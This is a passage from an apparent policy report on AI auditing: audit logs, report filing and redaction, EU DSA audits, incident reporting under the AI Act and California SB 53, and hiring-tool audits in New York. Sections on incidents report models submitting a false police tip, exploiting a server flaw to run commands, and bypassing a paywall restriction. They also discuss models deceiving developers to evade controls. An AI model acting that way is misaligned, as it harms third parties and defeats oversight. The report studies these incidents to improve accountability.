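Completeness is difficult because none of these tools can detect an event that never reached them. Suppose the retailer received 6,000 applications but store managers rejected 300 by hand without entering them. A hash chain over the other 5,700 would pass every check. To find the gap, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder is not designed to ensure completeness. They suggest forcing an agent's actions through an attested gateway, which would make the log harder, but not impossible, to bypass.

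Test results can be incomplete in the same way. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. An enclave could have issued a valid proof of that score. To learn about the other scores, readers would also need a public list of every test the company had started.

These tools cannot show that a record was true when someone entered it. If a recruiter clicks "checked" without reading an application, a hash chain will preserve the false entry. Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a safety filter ran as proof of safety. In their tests, one filter missed 46% of the unsafe examples. The filter's code also has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. The auditor still has to interview recruiters, read a sample of applications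 and test the filter.

The retailer's vendor could also have one model tested in an enclave and use another for real applicants. A proof attached to each response would expose the switch, but only if the vendor ran its service in enclaves. Even then, the proof would cover the model but not the cut-off that the retailer applies to the model's scores.

### How much proof an audit needs

Ordinary precautions are enough for many audits. The retailer could let only the logging software write entries, give control of that software to someone outside the hiring team, and send the auditor a copy of the log each month. The auditor could then compare the copies with whatever the retailer presents later, and would still have them if the retailer lost the original. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite. Cryptography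 won't help if the main problem is that the company never logged its cut-off.

But access controls depend on administrators who work for the auditee, and copies spread applicants' personal data. At a frontier developer, some transcripts may be too dangerous to share outside the company. Depositing a hash avoids relying on the auditee's administrators and doesn't disclose the records. It costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even at the retailer.

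Enclaves take far more effort, including legal agreements and code review. They make most sense when both sides have secrets and a wrong result could be disastrous, such as when a government uses hazardous questions to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Shared procedures could reduce the effort. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

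Stronger proof is most justified at the highest assurance levels, where the auditor can't assume that the developer is honest. A sealed test can't rule out undeclared models, so the auditor would also need to compare the developer's total computing use with the models it has declared, using measurements that the developer can't edit.

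## Who receives the audit report, in what form and by when

Even an audit with tamper-evident records achieves little if the retailer can keep the report to itself. The framework has to specify who receives the report, in what order, and who can delay or change it before it reaches them.

| Recipient | Version | Who can delay, edit or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers responsible for the tool | Draft | Managers can delay it by replying late; the auditor decides on every edit |
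| The auditee's board | Full final report | Managers, if it passes through their hands |
| Regulator | Full final report, with the auditee's reply | Whoever files it |
| Customers, such as employers that buy an audited tool | Summary, or the full report under a confidentiality agreement | The auditee, unless the contract promises a copy |
| Public | Redacted report or summary | The auditee, within legal limits |

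Managers see the draft first because auditors make mistakes. Suppose the retailer's managers show from the original files that 13 of the 79 rejected applications from women at the new store were duplicates. Removing them raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to the minimum of 0.80, so the auditor has to correct the finding. If the managers instead argue that the auditor should have counted only applicants who can work weekends, they are disputing a judgment, so the finding stands and the auditor prints their reply beside it.

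Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct errors and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points in the audit, and would keep their replies in the final record. Arbitration could settle remaining disagreements if it doesn't delay the audit for long. A deadline for comments, such as ten working days, would stop managers from stalling. A list of every change between the draft and final versions, with the reason for each, would show whether managers had negotiated the wording. The auditor should then send the final report straight to the board, so that the managers who chose the cut-off can't soften it first.

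### Should the auditee or the auditor file the report?

One reason to let the auditee file the report is that it knows which details are trade secrets or personal data. Another is that its staff may speak more openly to an auditor who doesn't report to the regulator. The argument for having the auditor file instead is that an auditee with a bad result has a reason to delay or soften the report, and a regulator who sees only what the auditee sends can't tell what is missing.

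Suppose the retailer and its auditor disagree about whether to count people who can't work weekends. If the retailer files the report itself, it could dismiss the auditor before the report is final and hire another who counts only people free at weekends. The second auditor would get a ratio of 0.88, and the regulator would see a pass. Confidentiality is a weak reason to allow this, because the ratio is hardly a trade secret and a regulator can keep the report private.

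The argument about cooperation is stronger. If the auditor sends the 0.70 to the regulator against the retailer's wishes, staff may give next year's auditor only what the contract requires. A legal right of access would secure the documents, but it wouldn't make staff candid. Having the auditor file the report also wouldn't stop the auditor from toning down the draft to keep the client. The auditor may also fear a lawsuit, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith.

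One compromise is for the retailer to file the full report while the auditor sends the regulator a short notice on the same day. The notice would give the report's date, the number of adverse findings and a hash of the file, so the regulator could detect a missing or edited report without seeing any secrets. The auditor would also have to tell the regulator when an audit starts and whether it ends early. Otherwise, the retailer could dismiss the auditor before the report was finished without the regulator knowing. At the highest assurance levels, which assume that the auditee may be dishonest, the auditor should file the full report directly.

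### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried, on a large scale, having audited companies file the reports themselves. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits check whether companies meet duties such as explaining why they removed a post, and they cover some algorithms, including those that recommend content. The first 19 reports came out in late 2024.

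The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) forbids the platform from interfering with the report. The contract between platform and auditor must include a procedure for resolving disputes, and the auditor must attach the contract to the report. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible. The auditor can accompany any conclusion other than "positive" with recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out.

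The platform then sends the report "without undue delay" to the European Commission and the national regulator in the country where it is based. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The Commission explains that the platform must publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit report.

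Together, these steps can delay publication by months. X's second audit covered the period up to 30 June 2025, and the auditor's report is dated 1 September. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), that year's reports appeared in late November, about five months after the period ended. If material changes occur at random an average of four times a year, as in the earlier model of audit intervals, the chance of at least one in five months is about 81%, so a finding may be out of date before the public can read it.

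X's first audit shows that these rules can make a disputed finding public but may not get the company to act on it. The auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, even on duties that the Commission was investigating. X had chosen and paid FTI and filed the report itself, but the criticism became public because the law required it. Albert reports that X then hired a new auditor, BDO, rather than work towards FTI's recommendations.

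In the second round, X got no negative conclusion on any individual duty, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). X may have improved, or BDO may have been more lenient than FTI, the previous auditor. Requiring auditors to file their reports themselves would not have shown which explanation is right, because X did file FTI's report. Requiring companies to give the regulator a reason for replacing an auditor would more directly address the risk that they switch to a more lenient one.

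### Why the published reports are hard to compare

The Commission gave every auditor the same template, partly to make the reports comparable. They still differ in ways that a template can't fix.

The biggest difference is in the audit criteria. The main example in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) is EY's audit of Facebook, which used the wording of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, for example. EY's contract, which anyone can read because it is attached to the report, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation".

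Platforms must send records of their moderation decisions to a public database "without undue delay", and YouTube was also judged against its own limit, which was four days. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that YouTube missed that limit for 14% of its records and was rated partly compliant. A platform that allowed itself 30 days could send its records later than YouTube did and still pass.

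Auditors also disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating a platform. EY drew no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, reasoning that the investigation might turn up contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law. KPMG notes that in the second round, open investigations led to a negative overall opinion for X but no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram.

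The reports also cover periods of different lengths. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) covers a full year, while X's next report (2025) covers ten months.

As a result, two careful readers can count the same reports differently. KPMG found that Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in the first round. Zornetta's table shows 11 of the 19 services with no negative conclusions, probably because it puts many failures in a separate "partly compliant" column. In the second round, KPMG found that Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions. But Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every duty in the article, which may have inflated the share.

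The overall opinion is even less informative, because under the Commission's rules one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 80 duties and an independent 1% chance of failing each one would have a 55% chance of a negative opinion. In the second round, 19 of 23 services got a negative opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative. By Zornetta's count, Booking.com had 17 negative conclusions in the first round and Google Play had one, but under the rule both get a negative opinion.

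The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round of audits to 79% in the second. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, sees this as steady improvement. That may be right, but the second round included four new platforms and at least one new auditor, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

A positive conclusion can also hide a contradiction. X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions, but the public database held no records of X using automated means. The auditor still found that X complied with its duty to submit records. Zornetta wants platforms to explain how the totals in their reports match the database, and regulators and others to agree on standard criteria. Holznagel would rather have auditors interpret the law themselves and regards differences between them as useful. Either approach would improve on letting each platform define its own duties. For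 a measurable duty such as a time limit, a common standard is better, because readers can't compare two platforms without one.

### What a report should contain

Brundage and colleagues list the main contents of a report: its scope, including what the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The auditor can also supply the findings as a data file, so that a regulator with 500 reports doesn't have to copy figures out of 500 PDFs. For the finding at the new store, one entry might look like this:

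| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Report identifier and version | 2027-0412, version 1 | Mistaking a correction for the original |
| Auditee and auditor | Company registration numbers | Losing track when a company changes its name |
| System | Tool version, model version, cut-off of 70 | Applying the finding to a later version |
| Period and population | June; all 200 men and 100 women who applied | Comparing a month with a year |
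| Criterion | Women's selection rate at least 0.80 of men's | Hiding how the auditor interpreted the rule |
| Result | 21/100 against 60/200, ratio 0.70 | Reporting a percentage without its denominator |
| Conclusion and assurance level | Not met; reasonable assurance | Confusing a light check with a thorough one |
| Validity conditions | Same model and cut-off | Relying on an expired finding |
| Status | Disputed; reply attached | Dropping the auditee's objection |

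If the duplicate applications were found only after filing, the auditor would issue version 2 with a ratio of 0.80. Version 1 would stay available, with a note of who replaced it, when and why, so that a company could not quietly swap an unfavourable report for a better one.

Identifiers also matter for the auditee's response. In its reply to the 2025 audit, X (2025) identified the report by its date and the words "To be published here". A permanent identifier would let readers match the reply to the report even if X later moved them.

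Deadlines need a clear starting point and proof of receipt. The DSA's three-month publication deadline runs from the day the platform receives the report, so a late auditor also delays publication. Counting the deadline from the end of the audited period would avoid that. The regulator's system could return a signed receipt with the time and a hash of the file, showing what the retailer filed and when.

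### Company websites and public registers

Each platform publishes its DSA reports on its own website. This is cheap and needs no new institution, but readers have to find each platform's page, and the company controls the files. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a private firm, Tremau, keeps the consolidated list of reports.

It can also be hard to tell whether a missing report is late. KPMG found no audit report from the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX by December 2025. The law gives newly designated platforms four months before the first audited year begins, a year to complete the audit and three more months to publish. Temu, designated on 31 May 2024, had until about the end of December 2025, and XNXX until about February 2026. A central register could list each deadline in advance and mark any missing report as overdue the day after it passes.

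A register would cost money to run, and it could make results look more comparable than they are. The DSA Observatory examined one duty, on how influencers disclose advertising, at eight platforms. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently. A register that listed only the eight passes would hide that difference, so each entry should include the auditor's interpretation. The register could hold the data file, the public version and a hash of the full report, while the regulator keeps the confidential full report on a separate system. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar public tracker for frontier AI, showing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest conclusions.

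### Redaction and tiered access

The public version should omit some details. An applicant's medical history is private, and a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Article 42 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets a platform remove information that might reveal confidential material, create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must still send regulators the complete report, with its reasons for each removal.

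The Commission's guidance makes these redactions easier to review. Platforms should black out text visibly instead of deleting it, and must justify each redaction separately. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, disclosing it would probably cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the law.

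The exact instructions the retailer's vendor gives the model might pass this test, since a competitor could copy them. The impact ratio of 0.70 might meet the first two conditions, because few people know it and publishing it could hurt the retailer's reputation. It would fail the third, because the retailer's interest in avoiding embarrassment doesn't outweigh applicants' interest in knowing how the tool treats them.

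For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of access to the report. The board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

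Even a fair summary can leave readers unable to judge the evidence. For instance, outsiders could read METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring but not the withheld examples that contributed to them. Someone independent of the company therefore needs access to the full report for as long as the auditor keeps the working papers. The auditor could also put the report's paragraphs in a Merkle tree, so that readers could check that the visible paragraphs match the filed report without learning what the hidden ones contain.

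Each redaction should also have a review date. If a developer blacks out a security flaw in March and fixes it in May, the reason for secrecy may be gone by June.

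## Channels for urgent findings and outside reports

Suppose the retailer's auditor discovers in the second week of an audit that the hiring tool gives a score of zero to everyone who mentions a disability. The final report is six weeks away, and managers then have two weeks to comment on it. The retailer gets about 115 applications a week. If one applicant in 20 mentions a disability, the tool will reject about 46 more of these applicants before the report reaches the board. The auditor should tell the retailer the same day, so that it can switch the tool off and prevent these rejections.

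A finding is urgent if harm is happening or about to happen and someone could prevent it by acting before the final report. A gap in the recruiters' training records can wait. For urgent findings, a framework has to settle:

- trigger: what has to be reported
- clock: how long the reporter has, and from when
- reporter: who has the duty to report
- recipient: who gets the first notice
- correction: how the reporter updates a notice that was incomplete or wrong

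### Trigger, clock and correction

Requiring proof before anyone reports would waste the time that an urgent channel is meant to save. Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time and an early warning of a real danger prevents $500,000 of harm. Reporting is worthwhile if the danger has even a 1% chance of being real. The threshold should be higher where false alarms do more harm, for example if each one makes a hospital switch off a diagnostic tool.

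When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how long it is. Suppose the fault in the hiring tool begins on 1 March, the retailer notices it on 20 March and the vendor confirms the cause on 10 April. A 15-day deadline would fall on 16 March if it ran from the start of the fault, on 4 April if it ran from the day the retailer noticed, and on 25 April if it ran from confirmation. Counting from the start of the fault sets a deadline that passes before anyone knows there is something to report, while counting from confirmation lets a slow investigation delay the report. Counting from the day the retailer noticed avoids both problems, but it gives a company no reason to look for faults.

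An auditor can establish when the auditee became aware of a finding by sending it a dated written notice. If the auditee then misses the deadline, the auditor should be free to go to the regulator. The audit contract has to allow this explicitly, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise forbid it.

The first notice can be short, covering what the auditor saw, what is still uncertain and what the auditee has done so far. Later notices should correct it without replacing it, so that a reader can see what each side knew on each date.

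### Article 73 and SB 53

Two laws on urgent reporting differ on these choices. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the EU AI Act's rules for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Article 73 | SB 53 |
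|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
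| Deadline | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Clock starts | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | When the developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk |
| Reporter | Provider, or in some cases the deployer | Developer |
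| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Contents | No list in the article | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use |
| Correction | An incomplete first report may come before the complete one | Developer may file an amended report |
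| Confidentiality | Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

The tool's fault with disabled applicants would probably come under Article 73 as a breach of fundamental rights law. The vendor must report the incident as soon as it finds that its tool probably caused it, and within 15 days at the latest. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The retailer can stop using the tool in the meantime.

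The retailer may know about the fault before the vendor does. The European Commission's draft guidance passes the duty to report to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The Commission also published a draft reporting template for public comment, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A template can standardise what companies write, but they must still judge which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of judging that threshold uniformly as a key problem.

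SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model broke into another company's servers and nobody got hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic or the model had deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Developers therefore don't have to report many near misses, although these may be the best warning of something worse.

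The penalty for failing to report is also small. It applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its code of practice requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that these reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The code handles corrections better than SB 53, which doesn't require a developer to update its first report when it learns more.

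A fast report achieves little if its recipient can't act on it. Under Article 73, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review reports and pass them on, but doesn't let it shut a model down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that state officials recommended adding an emergency shutdown power and expanding incident reporting in November 2026. Neither proposal is law yet.

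### The false tip in Philadelphia

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. Detection therefore took at least 62 days and reporting at most 19, some of which Anthropic may have spent confirming what had happened.

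| Delay | Length | Rule that would have shortened it | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 62 days | Scan everything that AI agents send to outside websites, every day | At least 61 |
| Reporting | At most 19 days | Tell the affected organisation within 15 days of discovery | At most 4 |
| Reporting | At most 19 days | Tell the affected organisation within 24 hours of discovery | At most 18 |

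Even a strict reporting deadline would have removed less than a quarter of the total delay. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would have helped with detection, because their deadlines start only when someone notices the problem. The tip also fell below both laws' thresholds because nobody was injured and there was no serious damage. If either law had applied, the 15-day report would have gone to a regulator, and neither law would have required anyone to tell the police department that received the tip.

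Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company contacted the police, describes several kinds of unintended action, including a model submitting a sensitive form. In other cases, models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to access data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Mitchell notes that the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources.

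The Philadelphia police still called the delay unacceptable, with good reason. The model was working on random pages, so the low impact was partly luck. Another false tip might have named a real person and sent detectives to their home. A trigger based only on actual damage would miss such cases, so the framework should also cover certain actions regardless of the result, such as an AI agent contacting the police or an emergency service without permission.

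Prompt disclosure can also help other companies find their own problems. OpenAI's 21 July announcement of the Hugging Face incident prompted a review in which Anthropic found the first three intrusions by its own models. Anthropic disclosed them nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

### Sorting reports from outside

A rejected applicant, a researcher or a police officer may notice a problem before the company does. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them.

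An open channel needs a way to sort incoming reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious, and recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about the serious ones.

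Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. This saves work, but it ranks reports by sender instead of by danger, and developers have more reason than the public to play an incident down. A better initial review would establish, for every report, whether the harm is still going on, how bad it could get, whether anyone can undo it, and who could stop it.

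Suppose the office receives 1,000 public reports a year, of which ten describe a present danger. In a quick first reading, staff catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or about 50. That leaves a manageable 59 reports to follow up urgently, about one in seven of which describes a present danger. But the first reading has missed one dangerous case, so someone still has to read the other 941 reports more carefully within a few weeks.

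Duplicate reports can help the office spot a widespread problem, though they are also a nuisance. If 12 applicants complain about 12 employers, each complaint may look minor until someone notices that all the employers use the same hiring tool. The office should therefore group reports by system as well as by company. It should also keep each original, because one may contain a detail that the others lack, such as the date when the scores changed.

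False alarms are unavoidable, and punishing people for honest mistakes would also discourage accurate reports. But a competitor or an angry customer could flood the channel with made-up reports. Staff can ask for evidence they can check, such as a screenshot or the time of a conversation. They can give lower priority to a sender who has repeatedly made things up, but they shouldn't ignore that sender.

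### Protection for people who report

Employees often know the most about a danger and face the greatest personal risk in reporting it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's earlier protections covered only reports of legal violations. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger that doesn't involve a violation.

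An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can also intervene while the case is pending, and must consider whether the punishment would scare other employees out of speaking up.

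The new protection doesn't cover engineers outside the risk teams, although California's general whistleblower law still protects their reports of legal violations. It covers disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with suitable authority, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It also doesn't protect independent researchers. A company could offer them a safe harbour, a written promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith and report their findings privately first.

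Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. Updating an anonymous employee requires a two-way system, such as a mailbox that the employee opens with a case number. Investigators can also use this system to ask questions.

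An anonymous reporter may be identified if few people knew the facts. If only four employees have read a transcript, for example, a report that quotes it narrows the possible sources to those four. An outside body could receive the report and pass on the substance without the quotation, but investigators would then have less to check.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. The researchers responded on 8 October with an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

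*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared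 that the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the dismissed employees shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A developer needs rules about confidential material, since a careless message to an evaluator could expose a security flaw. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees say less to the next evaluator. SB 53's new protection would not cover a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

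An audit contract can reduce this uncertainty before work starts. It could name the employees who may speak to the auditor, list the material that needs clearance, and appoint someone to answer within a day when staff are unsure about a document. It could also forbid the company from punishing anyone who follows these rules, and require it to tell the auditor if it dismisses a named employee during the audit. The company could still dismiss someone for breaking a rule, but it would have to say which one.

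## Two laws compared: hiring tools in New York City and frontier developers in Illinois

An audit contract binds only a company that signs it, but New York City and Illinois have made some audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish one kind of calculation for each automated tool they use in hiring or promotion. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

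| Choice | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers and employment agencies that give an automated tool enough weight in their decisions | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Start | City has enforced the law since 5 July 2023 | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
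| Timing | Within a year before the tool's use | No link to a model's release |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly |
| Metrics | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks; quality of its internal controls |
| Pass threshold | None | No number; the auditor describes material deviations |
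| Evidence | Selection data, which employers using the same tool may pool | All materials the auditor reasonably needs; developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed plus five years |
| Submission | Employer posts a summary on its website | Within 30 days of receiving the report, developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state |
| Urgent reports | None, but anyone can complain to the city | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
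| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws let the company choose its own auditor, and neither requires a new audit when a system changes. The lack of a re-audit requirement matters more in New York City, where the audit measures how a tool behaves, than in Illinois, where auditors will mainly examine procedures.

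### Who decides whether the law applies

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

The law applies if the retailer ranks applicants by a total in which the tool's score counts for 40%, experience for 30% and availability for 30%. If the retailer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law probably stops applying, although the tool is the same. The score may still determine nearly all of the ranking if most applicants have similar experience and can work the same hours.

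The retailer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone. The law also binds only the retailer, not the software vendor, which usually holds the technical information an auditor would want.

Illinois uses thresholds that are much harder to dispute. From 2027, a large frontier developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can then see which companies must have an audit and notice when an audit is missing. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

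The thresholds also leave gaps. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train the world's most capable model without having to undergo an audit, although it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model. A large company could also train a dangerous model without an audit if it used slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, and the Act's incident rules wouldn't cover that model either.

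### A search for 391 employers' audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits as a job seeker would, in October and November 2023, about four months after the city began enforcing Local Law 144. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates and leading internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

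| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers the law covered, so the 5% that published audits can't be read as a compliance rate. The 14 published audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 employers used covered tools, but only 7% if 200 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit can't count as a violation because an outsider can't tell why it is missing. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may also have paid for an audit and not published the result.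 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The study could both undercount and overcount disclosures. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The list also deliberately included employers identified in an earlier search, which had found audits from 14 employers. About 11 of those would land in the sample by chance, so 5% probably overstates how often employers like these publish audits.

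Searches a year later found more audits, but still not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, roughly ten.

### Why the published ratios look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study's audits were below 0.80, but this may understate how often hiring tools disadvantage people by sex or race. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guideline. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

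Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to hide an audit that finds a low impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one doesn't violate it, but publishing the result could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. An employer that hides the audit risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a lawsuit could cost far more. It is unclear whether the city would count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement.

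Selective publishing can make bad results look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.80. If 25 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only one of the 50 with bad results does, readers will see 26 audits, one of them bad. They would conclude that about 4% of tools have a problem, when the true figure is 50%.

The Cornell data can't prove that this happened. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions and may have stopped using the tool. The count of 386 may also make the tools look better than they are. The most-selected group in each comparison always has a ratio of exactly 1, so if the count includes those groups, excluding them would somewhat raise the share of ratios below 0.80.

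Auditors had also left out about 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups. The city's rules let them exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. This makes sense for the retailer, where 2% of 6,000 applications is 120 people. But employers can pool their data, and in a pool of a million applications the same rule could exclude a group of 19,000, which is more than enough for a precise ratio. A minimum number of people would solve the problem better than a minimum share.

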